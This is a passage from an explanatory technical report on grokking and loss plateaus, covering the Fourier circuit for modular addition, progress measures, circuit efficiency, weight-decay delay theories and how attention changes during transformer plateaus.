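Power and colleagues first reported this late rise in test accuracy in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Unlike a network stuck at chance on sparse parity, a grokking network already fits its training set before test accuracy rises, because it has memorised the answers.

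Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied one-layer transformers that learned to add modulo 113, so that 50 + 70 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the networks trained on 30% of them. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs, then rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here took a single training step.)

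### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. At *frequency* k, the number x sits at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/113. For k = 14, the number 50 sits at 70° and the number 70 at 242°. Their angles add up to 312°, where 7 sits.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. The embeddings supply these for a and b, and the middle of the network combines them:

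cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the cosine is 0.34 × (−0.47) − 0.94 × (−0.88) = 0.67, and the sine is 0.94 × (−0.47) + 0.34 × (−0.88) = −0.74. The final layer then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. With one frequency, some wrong answers score very close to 1, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the scores for 50 + 70, assuming the five frequencies have equal weight.

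| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The evidence that the network uses this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowers the test loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from which the final layer reads the cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing. In four other runs, the network learned the same algorithm with three or four mostly different frequencies.

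### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier stages of training. They split the output scores into waves across all pairs (a, b) and defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves at the five key frequencies remain, along with a constant.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training set when everything except those waves remains.

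If restricted loss falls while test loss stays flat, the general circuit is improving even though the full output is not. If excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat, the network has come to depend on the circuit for training examples it had memorised.

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
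|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Circuit formation starts 8,000 epochs before test loss begins to drop, a fractional lead of 0.85. However, restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is not finished when the output starts to change. By contrast, in the clearest case of silent alignment, on whitened images, the internal change was complete long before the loss changed.

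Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, applied the same method to *group operations*, in which two elements of a set combine to give a third. In their main task, the elements were the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to output the single reordering with the same effect as performing both in a row. It learned to represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and choose the answer that best matched the product. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

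This network took much longer. Circuit formation ran from about epoch 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup lasted until 120,000. The table compares the two networks under three ways of dating the changes.

| Internal change | Output change | Lead, addition | Fractional lead | Lead, reorderings | Fractional lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation starts | Cleanup starts | 8,000 | 0.85 | 84,800 | 0.97 |
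| Formation is half over | Cleanup is half over | 6,300 | 0.54 | 58,900 | 0.57 |
| Formation ends | Cleanup starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.97 also somewhat overstates the lead, because the network learned two circuits at very different times. One tracks only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. It appeared around epoch 250, but it can only narrow the answer to 60 possibilities. The other can identify the answer by itself, but it appeared only around epoch 50,000. Dating the internal change to that point gives a lead of 37,000 epochs and a fractional lead of 0.43.

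### How memorisation can hide a circuit

A circuit that gives the right answer may not raise test accuracy, because the memorising part of the network also contributes to the output. This contribution favours the right answer on training pairs but is more or less arbitrary on other pairs.

Suppose that for a new pair, the general circuit scores the right answer 5 points above each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorising part adds independent, normally distributed noise to every score. The network outputs the answer with the highest total score.

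| Standard deviation of the noise | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 91% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% |

The circuit is identical in every row, with a restricted loss of 0.56. But when the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the full test loss is above 8, which is worse than the loss of 4.7 from giving every answer the same probability.

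We can't tell from a jump in test accuracy alone whether the circuit grew or the memorising part shrank, because doubling the circuit's scores would raise accuracy as much as halving the noise from the memorising part. In the modular-addition run, both happened during cleanup. Weight decay drives the removal of the memorising part.

Chughtai and colleagues also describe the memorised solution as noise that obscures the general one. Some of this noise remains even after training. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the key frequencies from a trained network's final output scores, the test loss fell by 70%.

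### How far the measures support an early lead

Restricted and excluded loss use the frequencies of the finished network, which nobody could have known at epoch 1,400. This is a fairly small problem, since the curves looked broadly similar when Nanda and colleagues calculated the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value. But an observer would still have to know that the network was going to use waves, which would be hard to know for a new task.

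These measures also may not count as internal. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues calculated them from the output scores, so anyone with the scores for every input pair could do the same without looking inside the network. Their measure of the weights themselves, which tracks how far the embeddings and output weights concentrate on a few frequencies, gives a shorter lead. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already falling.

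The filter behind restricted loss may also make the circuit look better than it is. It fits each wave to the scores for all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, whose scores already favour the right answers. Some of that information can leak into the filtered scores for test pairs, even if the network has only memorised the training pairs. The leak probably doesn't explain the main result, because restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorisation phase. Restricted accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues also found to improve before grokking, is more easily affected, because even a tiny leak can change which answer scores highest.

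The measures also do not predict when test accuracy will rise. In all five runs, memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400, but grokking came at different times. The start of formation would therefore come at about the same epoch in each run, whether grokking followed soon after or much later. Restricted loss does bend when grokking begins, but by then the output is already changing. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting the transition in advance.

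It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer.

### Uncovering the general solution early

A more direct test is to take a network from the plateau, remove the memorising part and see whether test accuracy jumps. Swaroop (2026) came close to doing this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using networks from the start of the plateau. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 97. When training accuracy first reached 99%, test accuracy was 0%.

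For each hidden unit in a training checkpoint, Swaroop found the strongest wave in the unit's weights and replaced the weights with an ideal wave of the same frequency and phase (where the wave starts). Accuracy on new pairs rose to 85%, averaged over 15 runs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the information must have come from training. The frequencies were taken from the checkpoint's own weights, so the result doesn't depend on knowing those of the finished network.

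However, the replacement not only removed memorisation but also gave every wave a clean shape and the same size, which the network had not yet learned to do. When Swaroop kept the learned sizes and offsets, accuracy was much lower. The network had therefore learned many of the right frequencies and phases by the time it finished memorising, but it did not yet have a complete circuit.

Such hidden structure doesn't guarantee that test accuracy will ever rise, so using it to predict grokking can give false alarms. Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training labels wrong. When these networks finished memorising, replacing their weights with ideal waves gave 68% accuracy on new pairs. At the end of training, the replacement gave 96%, but the networks themselves got only 0.4% right.

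The procedure can also miss a solution that works. Networks with tanh units reached over 99% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 0.8% after the replacement because their phases followed a slightly different rule.

Comparing networks that grok with networks that only memorise is a good way to identify internal changes that wrongly suggest a general solution is forming. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) makes this comparison for another common signal, a fall in the effective rank of the weights. The fall usually comes after both memorisation and the rise in test accuracy, so its timing alone can't show which of them it is related to.

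Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, avoided much of the hindsight by calculating before training where the network's embeddings could end up. For the 120 reorderings, group theory leaves two candidate subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 input dimensions. In 20 ordinary runs, the networks memorised the training set after a median of 390 steps and reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 64,050.

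A random network has about 13% of its embedding, measured by squared size, in each of the two subspaces. The median share in the subspace that eventually dominated was 55% when test accuracy reached 95%, and 91% at the end of training. By this measure, nearly half of the internal change came after the output change.

In the same runs, the delay looks more like slow growth of the useful circuit, with memorisation as an additional obstacle, than like memorisation hiding a finished circuit. At step 10,000, 96% of the general part of the output came from the circuit that distinguishes only even from odd reorderings. The more useful circuit overtook it only at the end of the delay. The accuracy of the memorising part on its own had fallen to 2% while test accuracy was still below 3%. That part may still have added noise, since low accuracy doesn't mean that its scores were small.

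Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the position of the embeddings affects the timing. They paused each run at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the target subspace and resumed training. The networks then grokked a median of 2.4 times sooner, compared with only 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation towards a random subspace. This is good evidence that the position of the embeddings helps determine when the output changes, though the experiment strengthened the general solution and did not remove the memorising one.

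### Hidden progress without a memorising circuit

Similar hidden progress occurs without neural networks. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) used a *recursive feature machine*, which fits the training data with kernel regression and then measures which input directions affect its predictions most. It gives those directions more weight in the next round.

According to Jeong and colleagues' summary of the result, features that implement the Fourier algorithm for modular arithmetic emerged gradually while the usual measures of performance stayed flat. The machine doesn't use gradient descent, so the delay can't come from gradient descent slowly shrinking a memorising circuit, and gradual feature growth is enough to produce it. Here too, the researchers identified the relevant features after training.

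A delayed drop in test error doesn't require memorisation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network trained on a small sample of noisy data with two modes. The network could not memorise the sample. Its training error levelled off while its test error stayed substantially higher, and then both fell abruptly when it learned the second mode. This isn't grokking as defined here, because training accuracy was never perfect. But it shows that a long-lasting gap between training and test error is not enough to infer that a memorising circuit is masking a general one.

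## How does weight decay set the length of the delay?

In many grokking networks, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Weight decay shrinks an unopposed weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, so any process that happens at the rate of weight decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. Theories differ on what this process is. In some, a general circuit grows during the delay, while in others an unhelpful part of the weights shrinks and nothing useful grows. Both processes can produce the same test accuracy curve.

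### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Cross-entropy loss always falls as the scores for the right answers rise, so it pushes the weights of both circuits up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. Once both circuits fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

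This leads to grokking if a circuit exists that works on new examples, if it is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and if it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these three ingredients are enough with a simulation of two ready-made circuits, whose strengths we can call g (general) and m (memorising). On training examples, both circuits add their strength to the score of the right answer. On new examples the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer instead, so the network is right only once g exceeds m. Weight decay adds the penalty

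λ(P_g² g^(2/κ) + P_m² m^(2/κ))

where P_g and P_m are the weight norms that each circuit needs for a strength of 1. As before, κ is the power by which the output grows when all the weights grow. It is 1.2 here, and λ is 0.005. (They write α for λ.) Each strength is a product of two numbers, as in the two-weight network described earlier, so a circuit that starts small also grows slowly. One of the two numbers starts at zero, and the table gives the starting value of the other.

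| Version | P_g | P_m | General circuit starts at | Memorising circuit starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| General circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls with training loss |

In the first version, g starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. Varma and colleagues don't derive this wait, but their equations explain it. The memorising circuit stops growing when the push from the loss balances weight decay, which happens when the right answer has a probability of about 0.88. The remaining error of 0.12 pushes on both circuits. Weight decay hardly affects the general circuit while that circuit is weak, so g grows exponentially, doubling about every 290 steps. Halving λ nearly halves the remaining error,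 which nearly doubles the wait. Without weight decay, g and m would stay in a ratio of 1 to 40,000 and test accuracy would never rise. So in this model weight decay both removes memorisation and stops the memorising circuit from using up the error that drives the general circuit's growth.

In an approximate solution of the equations, g reaches a tenth of its final strength around step 3,700 and overtakes m around step 5,100, a fractional lead of about 0.27. If we instead date the internal change to when g reaches half its final strength, the lead almost disappears. Changing λ scales both times by a similar factor, so the lead in steps should grow roughly as 1/λ while the fractional lead stays about the same.

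A real run had a longer lead. Varma and colleagues picked one modular-addition run at random and split its output scores into a general part and a memorising part. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500, the general part contributed more than the memorising part to the right answer's score, but test loss started to fall only around step 3,500, a fractional lead of 0.57. Some of this lead may come from the measurement, because the split, like the filter behind restricted loss, can leak memorised scores into the general part. The measurement also ignores the scores that the memorising circuit gives to wrong answers.

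Experiments on real networks also support the role of unequal speeds. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime. For each size, they separately measured how long the network took to memorise random labels with the same information content. Larger networks memorised much faster. Small ones generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became as fast as generalising, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye extrapolated the two times to predict that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

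### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit needs more weight to fit each additional example, whereas a general circuit already gets the example right. The memorising circuit, but not the general one, should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues confirmed this with networks that contained mostly one kind of circuit. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores on larger datasets, while networks dominated by the general circuit did not.

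At some *critical dataset size* the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, the network should end up memorising even if it has already generalised. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on every sum modulo 113 and then continued training them on a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The critical size depends on the relative efficiency of the circuits, so the theory predicts that it won't change with λ as long as there is some weight decay. As predicted, the curves of final accuracy against subset size were nearly identical for different values of λ. Weight decay therefore affects how fast one circuit replaces the other, but its exact strength doesn't determine which one the network ends up using.

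Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output. Varma and colleagues looked for this *semi-grokking* in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. In at least six, the network still had middling test accuracy at the end of the run, long after it had memorised the training set. In many others, the middling accuracy was temporary. One run stayed at about 55% for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient general circuit.

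However, the critical size depends on the weights a network starts from. Runs from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

The theory is better at predicting which circuit the network ends up using than when it will switch. It assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn without explaining why, and it doesn't explain why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. It also relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay.

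### A delay law based on the weight norm

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict the length of the delay from the size of the weights. Let V be the sum of the squared weights, with V_mem its value when the network has memorised the training set and V_post its value after grokking. Their law is

delay ∝ (1/(ηλ)) ln(V_mem/V_post)

In this theory, the gradient nearly vanishes after memorisation, and weight decay then shrinks the network's weights until their norm reaches the smaller norm of the general solution. If nothing opposes this shrinkage, V falls as e^(−2ηλk) over k steps, which makes the constant in the law ½.

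They tested the law on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten runs for each λ. Their *adjusted delay* is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by ln(V_mem/V_post), so it should be the same in every row. Unopposed decay would make it 500. The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out the norm term.

| λ | Steps to generalise | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Adjusted delay | λ × delay |
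|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 | 1,070 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 | 990 |

The law predicts the rough size of the delay. But the adjusted delay falls from 625 to 434 as λ increases, and the last column varies less, so in this sweep 1/λ alone predicted the delay better than the full law did. Truong and colleagues attribute the departure from 1/λ to a shrinking norm ratio, but in their own figures the ratio rises between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

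Weight decay of 0.01 or less produced no grokking within 15,000 steps. This fits the last column, which implies a delay of over 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01. With λ = 2, only three of ten runs generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average, and with λ = 5 none did. Such strong decay kept the weights too small for ordinary memorisation.

Other experiments also fit the law only loosely. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the delay had a correlation of 0.91 with the law's predictions. However, the delay was 3.6 times as long for the smallest modulus as for the largest, while the logarithm of the norm ratio was 1.7 times as large. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20 increased the time to generalise by a factor of about 120.

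The measured decay of V also suggests that the gradient did not vanish. Weight decay alone would shrink V, the squared norm, at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002 per step. Truong and colleagues fitted a slower rate of 0.0014, presumably because the loss was still pushing some weights up. The norm alone can't show whether those weights belonged to a growing general circuit. Truong and colleagues concluded that their optimiser, AdamW, sped up the shrinkage, because they compared the fitted rate with ηλ = 0.001.

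### The same curve without a growing circuit

A model with two weights can show delayed generalisation even though nothing useful grows during the delay. Suppose the output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the right answer depends only on the sign of x₁. By chance, x₂ is zero in every training example. The model quickly learns θ₁ ≈ 1 and gets every training example right. The training loss doesn't depend on θ₂, so only weight decay changes θ₂. If θ₂ starts at 10 and new examples have independent, normally distributed inputs, test accuracy rises as follows.

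| Time, in units of 1/(ηλ) | θ₁ | θ₂ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 | 100% | 94% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.07 | 100% | 98% |

The useful weight θ₁ is fully learned before the delay begins. Dating the internal change to the halving of θ₂ and the output change to 90% accuracy would still give a fractional lead of 0.80. The weight norm can therefore fall long before test accuracy rises, without any general circuit forming in between.

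Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this kind of relaxation exactly for models that are linear in their weights. Some directions in weight space affect predictions on the training set, and weights along them settle quickly. Other directions affect only new inputs, as θ₂ does. Along these, weight decay is the only force, and the number of steps until the leftover component shrinks from size A to size B is about

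((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(A/B)

where β is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over to the next. At λ = 0 the component never shrinks, so the delay is infinite.

The formula applies when weight decay is part of the loss, so that momentum amplifies its effect. Many optimisers instead apply the decay directly to the weights, and Kim shows that the factor (1 − β) then disappears. With β = 0.95, this makes the delay about 20 times as long for the same η and λ. Delays from different experiments are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each optimiser applies weight decay.

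Kim also tested the mechanism in a simulated linear model by rescaling the leftover component midway through training. This left every training prediction unchanged but shifted the time of generalisation by the predicted amount. For example, shrinking the component to a tenth of its size brought generalisation forward by about 1,100 steps.

A single small network that learned addition modulo 17 gave a more mixed result. Training accuracy was perfect after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90% after about 10,500. Over a sweep of 27 settings, the time to reach 90% test accuracy scaled almost exactly as (1 − β)/(ηλ) in the runs that reached it. But the component that should have been shrinking did so several times more slowly than predicted, as measured along directions fixed at step 2,000. Kim takes this as a sign that the network's features were still changing. The theory also doesn't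 explain why accuracy jumps so abruptly.

In nonlinear networks, a falling norm is compatible with either explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) summarises a theory by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) in which training has two stages when weight decay is small. The network first fits the training data, then moves slowly through the set of solutions that fit equally well, reducing its norm over a time of order 1/λ. In the two-weight model, that movement only shrinks θ₂, whereas in the circuit simulation, g must grow as m shrinks for the norm to fall without worsening the fit.

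To tell the two explanations apart, we need to measure the useful part separately and see whether it improves during the delay, because the timing of the accuracy curve can't distinguish them. In the two-weight model, an output based on θ₁ alone would be perfect from the start of the delay. If a general circuit is still growing, the filtered output should keep improving. For modular addition, the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues fell during the plateau, which supports a growing circuit, despite the doubts about their filter.

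### How leftover error can build features

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a reason why useful features keep growing after the network fits its training data. Their networks use squared loss, and weight decay stops the outputs from quite reaching their targets. Let Λ be the strength of the tangent kernel along one task direction, which measures how easily training can change the output in that direction. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the share of the target that remains as error is

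2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

when the kernel changes slowly. (They write λ_W for λ and rescale it to match their unit of time.) Directions that the network represents poorly keep the largest share of error. With λ = 0.005, it is 9% for Λ = 0.1 but only 0.1% for Λ = 10. This error can in turn strengthen the kernel along the same direction, while weight decay weakens it. When λ is much smaller than Λ, their equation for the balance simplifies to

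dΛ/dt = 2λ(Λ_final²/Λ − Λ)

If Λ starts near zero, the solution is

Λ(t) = Λ_final √(1 − e^(−4λt))

In this solution, λ sets the pace of every change. The kernel strength reaches half its final value at 0.07/λ and nine tenths at 0.42/λ. If new examples become correct at nine tenths, the fractional lead from the halfway point is 0.83, and if at six tenths, it is 0.36. The theory does not specify the kernel strength at which new examples become correct, so it predicts how the lead scales with λ much better than how long the lead is. It does explain how smooth growth can produce a jump in accuracy, which happens if many new examples become correct at nearly the same kernel strength.

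The derivation follows a single direction and assumes that the leftover error strengthens the kernel in that direction at a steady rate. Pracher and colleagues did observe the kernel changing at the expected stage. In a network that learned addition modulo 97, the kernel's wave patterns sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was at its ceiling for much of that time.

Pracher and colleagues also trained networks on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the runs that grokked, the time at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a smaller sweep with transformers, the time to reach 80% accuracy scaled the same way. They acknowledge that this scaling is weak evidence for feature learning, because linear models with fixed features show it too.

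### Grokking without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob show that a weak feature can cause a long delay without any weight decay. In their model, one input always equals s (ε in the paper) times the label, which is +1 or −1. This input determines the label, but its signal is weak when s is small. Another d inputs are pure noise. With n = 400 training examples and d = 360, the model can quickly use chance correlations in the noise inputs to fit about 90% of the variation in the training labels. A rough calculation puts training accuracy at about 99.9% by then.

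The useful input enters the output through a product of two weights, so it has to grow from a small start. Let θ be its contribution to the output, which should end up at 1, and let ρ = 1 − d/n. After the noise inputs have settled,

dθ/dt = 2sρθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

Without weight decay, θ follows the same S-shaped growth as an aligned mode in a linear network, slowed by the factor ρ. Growth is slower because the noise inputs have already removed most of the error that would drive θ up. If there are more noise inputs than examples, they can remove all of that error, and without weight decay θ then stops growing and test accuracy stays near chance.

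With s = 0.01 and θ starting at 0.001, θ passes 0.1 at a time of about 2,360, when test accuracy is still 51%. Accuracy reaches 95% at about 4,250, when θ is 0.83, so the fractional lead is 0.45. In this case, the useful part grows before accuracy rises even though λ is zero throughout.

Weight decay lengthens the delay because it shrinks the useful feature too. In the same example, the network takes about a fifth longer to reach 95% accuracy with λ = 0.0001. Above about 0.00017 it never reaches 95%, and in Gning and Dohmatob's experiments it failed to at λ = 0.001. In the other theories, stronger weight decay shortens the delay until it becomes too strong for the network to learn. An experimenter could therefore get evidence about the cause of a delay by raising λ slightly and checking whether the delay grows or shrinks.

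The model becomes slower still when the number of noise inputs approaches the number of examples. With d = 395, the noise interferes so much that θ must reach 0.94 for 95% accuracy. The gap between learning most of the useful feature and getting new examples right is also larger. Measured from θ = 0.5, the fractional lead is 0.28, compared with 0.19 for d = 360. These results assume that the useful input is present from the start, so they don't cover cases where the model must discover a feature such as a parity.

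### From fixed features to changing ones

Another explanation that doesn't require weight decay is that the network starts in the *lazy* regime, where its tangent kernel barely changes, and later enters the *rich* regime, where it learns new features. The initial kernel may fit the training set but generalise poorly. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) developed this account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Pracher and colleagues report that they could produce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, handwritten digits and modular addition by adjusting one setting that controls how lazy training is. In this account, the delay depends on how fast features change and how well the initial ones match the task.

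The strongest counterargument is that grokking also occurs in models that can't make the lazy-to-rich transition. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024) found it in linear models, and Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it can occur in ridge regression, where the features are fixed. So the transition can cause grokking but isn't necessary for it. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the transition may be one case of a more general pattern, in which something fast fits the training data before something slow generalises.

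If the account is right for a given network, the network's tangent kernel should start to change before its test accuracy rises. Pracher and colleagues report that Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) saw this in image classifiers. The kernel changed substantially before the delayed improvement, but the geometry of the network's representations followed the improvement more closely. A changing kernel may therefore indicate that features are changing, but not when they will become useful.

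## What do transformers learn during a loss plateau?

During a loss plateau, a transformer usually learns the easy parts of its task and starts to build what it needs for the rest. In some tasks, its attention shifts towards the relevant positions well before the loss drops. In others, the later layers are ready first, and attention changes only around the time of the drop.

A transformer processes its input as a list of *tokens*, such as words or digits. Each attention head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for every token. The head compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to determine how much weight, or *attention*, to give each of their values. For each token, it then adds up the weighted values and passes the sum to later layers.

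Suppose an attention head has to fetch one particular token out of 20. It starts with roughly equal attention to all of them, so the right token makes up only 5% of what it passes on, which gives the later layers only a weak training signal. The queries and keys get a gradient only through the later layers' use of the fetched value, so if those layers don't use it, shifting the attention doesn't change the output. The useful signal is a product vA, where A is the share of attention on the right token and v is how strongly the rest of the network uses it. At v = 0 and A = 0.05, v has a small gradient and the attention has none.

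This suggests that attention should change last. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves a version of this for a small attention model whose weights start at size ε. In the first stage of training, which takes time of order ln(1/ε), the other weights line up along one direction while the query and key weights stay at about ε. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer model, where the feed-forward weights and then the value weights learn while attention is still close to uniform.

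### A task where attention moves before the loss

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to compute moving sums. The input was 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output copies the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, so an input that starts 3, 5, 15 gives 3, 8, 3. Training used 256 new sequences at each step. The head used *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns query-key matches into shares adding up to 1. (Softmax can cause plateaus of its own by making gradients vanish.)

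During the plateau, the network got the first output right and mostly repeated itself after that. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs equal to the next output rose to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers. The hidden states at the later output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. This similarity appeared after the attention layer but not before it, as expected if the attention head gave every position much the same mixture.

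Gopalani and Hu measured what share of attention fell on the inputs that each output depends on. Evenly spread attention would give a share of about 0.08. The share climbed gradually to nearly 0.8 over training, and it rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Attention therefore began to rise roughly 100 steps before the loss began to drop sharply, a fractional lead of about two thirds. A strict threshold on attention would give a shorter lead, because attention was still improving during the drop. The measure requires knowing which inputs matter, but it doesn't require knowledge of the finished network.

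Repetition in the output also declined between steps 50 and 150, so counting repeated answers would have shown progress without examining the network's internals. The attention changed before the loss did, but not before every measure of the output.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention during training. When they multiplied it by 10 at the right positions from the start, the network learned faster and its hidden states never became as similar (their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6). Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. When they gave a new network the embeddings and the query and key weights of a trained one, and trained only the later layers, the network had no significant plateau. When they gave it trained feed-forward layers instead, the plateau remained. This is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck, though they don't explain why it is so slow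 to learn.

Gopalani and Hu found similar plateaus in several other tasks, including multi-digit addition, where the network first learned the final carry. They also tested language models on 100 science questions. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between hidden states started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. So these models also go through a phase of repetition and near-parallel hidden states very early in training. Gopalani and Hu didn't track attention in them, so they didn't test whether it changes first there too.

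### Attention patterns in language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* comes closer to testing this. It follows Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten runs per size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. The probability of the right answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, and the relevant attention patterns appeared in the same interval. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they would not have shown whether the attention patterns formed first within that interval.

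The researchers then ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns copied from the later one in the 16 heads where this helped most, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network must therefore have been able to use the right patterns before it had them. If anything in these models changed before the output did, it was this ability, and an observer could have detected it only by supplying patterns that the network hadn't yet learned.

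A similar transplant failed in the grid-filling network described at the start of this report. Gopalani and colleagues inserted the trained query, key and value weights at step 4,000, about 11,000 steps before the loss dropped, and the error on the gaps stayed at about 0.22. The later layers may not have been ready. The transplant may also have never produced the right attention patterns, because it copied the weights rather than the patterns themselves, and the position embeddings that those weights act on had not yet formed.

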